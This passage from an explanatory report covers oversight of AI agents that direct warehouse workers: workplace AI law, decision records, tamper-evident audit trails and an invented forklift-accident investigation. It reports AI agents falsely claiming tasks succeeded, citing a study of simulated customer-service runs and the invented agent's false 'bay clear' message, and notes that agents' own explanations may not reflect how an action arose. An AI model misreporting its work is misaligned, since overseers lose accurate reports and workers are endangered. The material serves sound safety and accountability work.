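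The penalty is $500 per violation, but public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. A collective agreement can waive the requirements if it does so explicitly and protects workers against algorithmic discrimination. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that protections for gig workers were removed from the bill.

SB 947 wouldn't apply to the decision to send Cho to the trailer. A broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered job assignments too, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. AB 1883, a companion law described in the same article, prohibits employers from using AI-powered surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states. It has an exception for safety, but the scope of that exception is still unclear. An agent that tries to read tiredness or frustration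 from a camera could come close to what the law prohibits. The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Which duties bind now

The dates matter because much of the publicity about these laws concerns duties that don't apply yet.

| Starts to apply | Who | Main duty for a coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Already | EU employers | Keep work safe; limit worker data; give human review of significant automated decisions; no emotion inference except for medical or safety reasons |
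| Already | US employers | Keep work free of recognised serious hazards; in some states, disclose warehouse quotas and protect breaks |
| 2 December 2026 | Platforms in the EU, under national laws | Explain and review automated decisions; leave account closures to humans |
| 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers of new products in the EU | Pay for injuries from defective software, without proof of carelessness |
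| 1 January 2027 | California employers | No AI-powered surveillance tools that infer emotions, with a safety exception |
| 1 July 2027 | California employers | No discipline or dismissal by software alone |
| 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in the EU | Provide effective oversight; inform workers; explain significant decisions |

The two December 2026 dates depend on national parliaments, since a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a member state turns it into national law. A delivery company that works in several countries should check the law in each one, because some states may be late and others may add stricter rules.

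## Recording instructions and investigating the ones that went wrong

After an agent's instruction leads to an injury, an investigator has to find out what data the agent had, what goal it was pursuing and who could have stopped the instruction. Ordinary warehouse software might record that a worker scanned in at bay 4 at 19:18, but it usually doesn't record why he was there. A decision record is the stored account of one instruction. A site needs one for every instruction, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter.

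### What a decision record contains

The examples in the table come from an invented accident described later in this section.

| Field | Question it helps to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data used, with the age of each item | Was the information false or out of date? | 14 pallets at bay 4, counted 2 minutes earlier |
| Task times, with their source | Did anybody measure this? | 15 minutes, a guess by the language model |
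| Goal and limits in force | What was the plan supposed to achieve, and under which rules? | 500 euros per late order; rule set 31 |
| Model, prompt and software versions | Did an update change the agent's behaviour? | Model unchanged for 40 days |
| Alternatives rejected, with their scores | Was a safer plan available? | Hold the truck for 30 minutes |
| Message sent, word for word | What did the worker think he had to do? | "Help clear bay 4. Truck leaves 20:00." |
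| Approval or override | Who decided, how quickly, on what information and for what reason? | Approved after 3 seconds; no reason given |
| What the worker did | Did he follow the instruction, change it or refuse? | Scanned in at 19:18 |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. On a shift, the main tool is the warehouse management system. The record should copy the values the agent read there, because somebody may have corrected them by the next morning. The record should also include the rejected alternatives, taken from the solver, which can list its next-best plans and their scores. If the language model lists them afterwards, it may invent options that the solver never calculated.

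Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that most systems record an approval as a click or a log entry outside the workflow, and that the log may not preserve what the person saw. In their design, the system stores the decision and the evidence for it before acting. A separate program, the only one with the credentials to act, then checks the approval against the action and the policy version. Their results come from reconstructing 271,035 recorded traces and from synthetic workflow plans, so they don't show how the design works with busy supervisors. But a site can easily copy the idea by saving the approval screen as the supervisor saw it.

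If the agent's own process writes the log, a crash after an action but before its log entry leaves the action unrecorded, and an attacker who has taken over the agent can make it write a false entry. *Janus* (2026) therefore records each action before it takes effect. For instructions to workers, a separate program would write the record and only then release the message to the scanner.

The record should also reveal tampering. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions to the people who own, approve or waive them. One common method gives each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody later changes an approval time, the fingerprints no longer match. That person could recalculate them all to hide the change,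 but the last one would then differ from a copy kept outside the system.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

If an investigator asks the agent why it sent a particular worker, the model composes a fluent answer from whatever text it has at that moment, so the answer may have little to do with how the instruction came about. The reasoning text that many models write before acting is better evidence because it was written at the time. It can reveal a false assumption, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

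An agent may also report that work is finished when it isn't. Advani (2026) calls this "false success" in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* and measured it in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by models from eight families. The agents handled requests to an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, such as changing a flight or processing a return. Software judged whether each run succeeded by comparing the system's final state with the required one, regardless of what the agent said.

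Advani counted how many of the 1,730 failed runs ended with the agent claiming success in its closing message. The agent did so in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones, although the paper's introduction gives a range of 44% to 52%. In both settings, only the agent could change the system. The share was 3% in the telecoms setting, where a simulated customer could check the result independently.

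Assuming every successful run ended with a report of success, about 12% of the success reports in the airline and retail settings were false, compared with 0.4% in telecoms.

The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that a second party who can check the work keeps an agent's reports honest. Only one setting had such a party. It produced 15 false successes, and its tasks also differed from those in the other settings. Advani makes no causal claim. Results also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, and newer models may do better.

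Having a second language model review the runs didn't help much, because confident closing words misled the reviewing models. When people had time to check only a tenth of the runs, the best of these models flagged 13% of the false successes for them. A simple classifier based on word statistics flagged 72%, though half of its warnings were false alarms.

None of this involved physical work. An agent in a warehouse has to infer from scans whether a pallet has moved, which might make false reports more common. But people at the next station notice quickly when nothing arrives. Until somebody measures how common false reports are, a site should require confirmation from a scan at the destination or from the person who receives the goods before the agent can close a task. The worker's own scan is weaker evidence, since somebody under time pressure may scan early.

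### How long to keep records, and who may read them

A worker may report a back injury weeks after the lift that caused it, so an employer has a reason to keep records of the agent's decisions for months. The AI Act will require employers to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. But Amazon's fine in France shows that a company has to justify each kind of data it keeps about workers, even if it keeps the data for only 31 days.

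Both demands are easier to meet if each record contains only the values used to produce one instruction, and the site deletes other scans sooner. The site could replace names with codes after a month and give the key to somebody outside line management. After an injury, a safety refusal or a complaint, it should stop deleting the records concerned. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend a standard retention period that an investigation can extend. They also note that some model developers store nothing for certain customers, so the employer should keep its own copy of the prompts and answers.

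Under the GDPR, workers can ask for a copy of their personal data and should normally get it within a month. It would be better to let them look up their instructions and the reasons for them on the same day, while they still remember the shift. The list of alternatives the agent rejected needs care because it contains data about colleagues. If the agent passed over a colleague because of a shoulder injury, the record should show only that he wasn't available for this task.

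The last field in the record could easily turn into surveillance. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, describes software at Barclays bank that tracked how long staff spent at their desks and on toilet breaks. A decision record needs to show whether a worker reached the bay, but it doesn't need to include the length of his toilet breaks. Managers should be able to open records only for a stated reason, and the system should log who opened them. If managers use the records for discipline, workers will stop reporting what happened.

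### An invented accident, from start to finish

The following accident and all its figures are invented. Emil, a packer without a forklift certificate, breaks his ankle at a truck bay during the evening rush. The supervisor gets help for him, then stops the agent in her area. The system owner copies the records before anyone repairs anything.

The investigator first has to align the clocks. The bay camera shows Emil scanning in at 19:22, but the warehouse system recorded the scan at 19:18, so she subtracts four minutes from every camera time.

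| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | Emil attends the theory day of a forklift course but takes no driving test; the training system stores "forklift: completed" | Course list |
| 18:52 | The shift manager types that the 20:00 truck must leave full, whatever it takes; the agent raises the cost of a late order from 5 to 500 euros | Decision record |
| 19:04 | The only certified driver at the bay starts her break | Attendance system |
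| 19:10 | The agent creates a task called "bay support" for 14 pallets and guesses 15 minutes | Decision record |
| 19:11 | The rule checker passes the plan, and the supervisor approves it after 3 seconds | Decision record |
| 19:18 | Emil scans in at bay 4 | Scanner |
| 19:26 | Emil reverses a forklift off the edge of the dock | Camera |
| 19:31 | The agent reports that bay 4 is clear; nine pallets are still there | Agent's message, photograph |

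Emil made a mistake by driving the forklift, but the message told him to clear the bay, and nobody can move a 400 kg pallet by hand. He tells the investigator he assumed the system knew who was allowed to drive. She asks him and the supervisor for their accounts before showing them the log, because people tend to fit their memories to a printed timeline.

She then replays the 19:10 decision in a copy of the system that can't send messages, using the same model, prompt and data. She changes one thing at a time and runs each version 20 times because the model's answers vary.

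| Possible cause | Change in the replay | Runs that send Emil | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None tested | Nothing | 17 of 20 | |
| Bad data | Emil's record shows no certificate | 16 of 20 | Store the driving test, not attendance |
| Missing limit | "Bay support" requires a forklift certificate | 18 of 20 | Tie the certificate to the pallets and the place, not the task's name |
| Both of these | Both changes together | 0 of 20 | Make both repairs |
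| Bad goal | A late order costs 5 euros again | 6 of 20 | Let only the site manager raise this cost |
| Bad estimate | The job takes the measured 45 minutes | 8 of 20 | Have a supervisor confirm guessed times |

The differences between 16, 17 and 18 are probably chance. The bad data and the missing limit each hid the effect of the other, so if the investigator had corrected only the certificate, she would have concluded that the bad data didn't matter. The rule checker didn't check for a certificate, and if it had, it would have found a record that wrongly listed Emil as having one. With both repairs, the checker blocks the plan every time. This result is reliable because the checker is ordinary software that gives the same answer to the same plan. If the block had depended on the language model, 20 clean runs would still have been consistent with a failure rate of about 15%.

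The goal and the time estimate made the instruction more likely. The goal counted each late order as a 500-euro loss, so nearly any move that might keep the truck on schedule looked worthwhile. The estimate was 15 minutes, so the job seemed to fit before eight o'clock. Correcting either one reduces the risk but does not remove it.

A replay can't test the approval, because a person gave it, so the investigator shows the original screen to eight other supervisors, mixed in with ordinary moves and at the same speed. With the original wording, "Emil to bay 4, bay support", one of the eight stops the move. When the screen also shows that the job needs a forklift, six of them stop it. The approval failed as a check mainly because the screen left out the forklift requirement. The site had also planned to flag guessed times for a closer look, but the flag appeared in small grey type, and this was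 the supervisor's 26th approval within an hour. Her name is the easiest to find in the log, but a more careful supervisor would probably have approved the move too.

The remaining safeguards also need testing. Emil could have refused, but he had never used the refusal button and didn't know it covered tasks he wasn't trained for. Nobody was injured as a result of the false report at 19:31, but it could have sent a truck driver into a bay with a damaged forklift.

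The investigation can't show that the two repairs would have prevented every such accident, because somebody else might have climbed onto the unattended forklift to help. A key that works only for certified drivers would stop that, whatever the agent does.

### Early signs in ordinary shift data

Most of these faults leave signs before anybody gets hurt. Someone at Emil's site might have noticed that two other people without certificates had scanned in at the bay that month. The thresholds below are suggestions.

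| Type of failure | Early sign | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | More overrides with the reason "wrong data"; people sent to empty shelves | A new supervisor who overrides more often |
| Bad goal | Trucks leave on time while breaks start late or disappear | One unusually busy week |
| Bad estimate | The same job overruns on most shifts | A run of damaged deliveries |
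| Missing limit | People scan in at machines they have no certificate for | Trainees with an instructor |
| Empty approval | Half of all approvals take under 5 seconds; planted errors get through | Many trivial moves |
| Overreaction | The same person moves three times in an hour, or returns within 15 minutes | A real breakdown |
| False completion | Work marked done and then reopened or redone | A customer who changed the order |
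| Lost trust | Edited time records, early scans, no refusals for months | A quiet season |

Small counts vary by chance. If a site normally has 12 overrides a week for wrong data, the standard deviation is about √12, or 3.5. A week with 15 is within normal variation, but a week with 20 or more is worth investigating. A site that tracks eight signs and investigates each one at two standard deviations above normal will get a false alarm roughly every five or six weeks, which is tolerable. It should also compare rates, such as overrides per hundred instructions, because an agent that sends twice as many instructions will get more overrides even if it hasn't got worse.

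Software can calculate most of these figures automatically. A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, summarised in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, recommends continuous indicators with automatic alerts for high-risk systems, along with regular performance tests. Someone still has to read the alerts, and that shouldn't be the floor supervisor during busy periods.

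### Reporting a serious accident

Rules on workplace injuries apply whether a person or an agent gave the instruction. In the United States, employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within 8 hours, and an amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours. The EU's framework directive requires employers to list accidents that keep a worker off work for more than three working days, and to report accidents to the authorities as national law prescribes.

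Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. They must report it as soon as they establish that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died. The first report can be incomplete. Providers must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, but they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. At Emil's site, a provider that corrected the meaning of "completed" overnight without first informing the authorities could break this rule.

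According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), serious incidents include those in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm to a person's health. Emil's broken ankle might well qualify, although the Act doesn't define serious harm precisely. The deadline can run from the day the employer, as deployer, becomes aware of the incident, so the employer should tell the provider immediately, without waiting to finish its own inquiry.

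It is unclear whether the duty to report incidents already applies to a coordinating agent. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026, but the duty depends on the high-risk classification, which the amended *Article 113* of the EU AI Act postpones to December 2027. An employer can avoid the uncertainty by writing the same reporting deadlines into its contract with the provider.

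The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes each incident involves one system and one event. Their examples concern fuel prices and financial markets, but the objection also applies to warehouses. If a picking agent and a packing agent together raise the pace until several workers have sore backs, no single instruction caused the injuries, and perhaps nobody would report them.

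### The missing public data

Public incident databases contain very little about AI agents that direct factory and warehouse workers. The AI Incident Database's *Warehouse workers* page lists one case, from 2018, in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 Amazon workers in New Jersey went to hospital. Its *Amazon fulfillment center workers* page covers the higher rates of serious injury at sites that use robots. Other entries concern older software, such as the Kronos scheduling program at Starbucks.

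The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. Its entry *Amazon Alters AI Productivity Monitoring After Worker Injuries Linked to Algorithmic Pressure* (2021) concerns software that tracked workers' idle time. A later entry, *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* (2026), reports no injury. None of these entries describes a language-model agent whose instruction injured a worker.

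This is weak evidence that such agents are safe. Few of them direct crews yet, and both databases rely heavily on news reports, which seldom cover a broken ankle. The entries also lack the logs that an investigator would need, as Ezell and colleagues point out. Official injury statistics don't fill the gap, because OSHA's injury form has a field for what the worker was doing just before the accident but none for who or what assigned the task. Emil's injury would therefore count as an ordinary forklift accident. GAO's *Worker Safety and Health*, from the audit office of the US Congress, recommends that OSHA improve its data on injuries in warehousing and delivery. Adding a question to the form about whether software assigned the task would make it possible to count these accidents.
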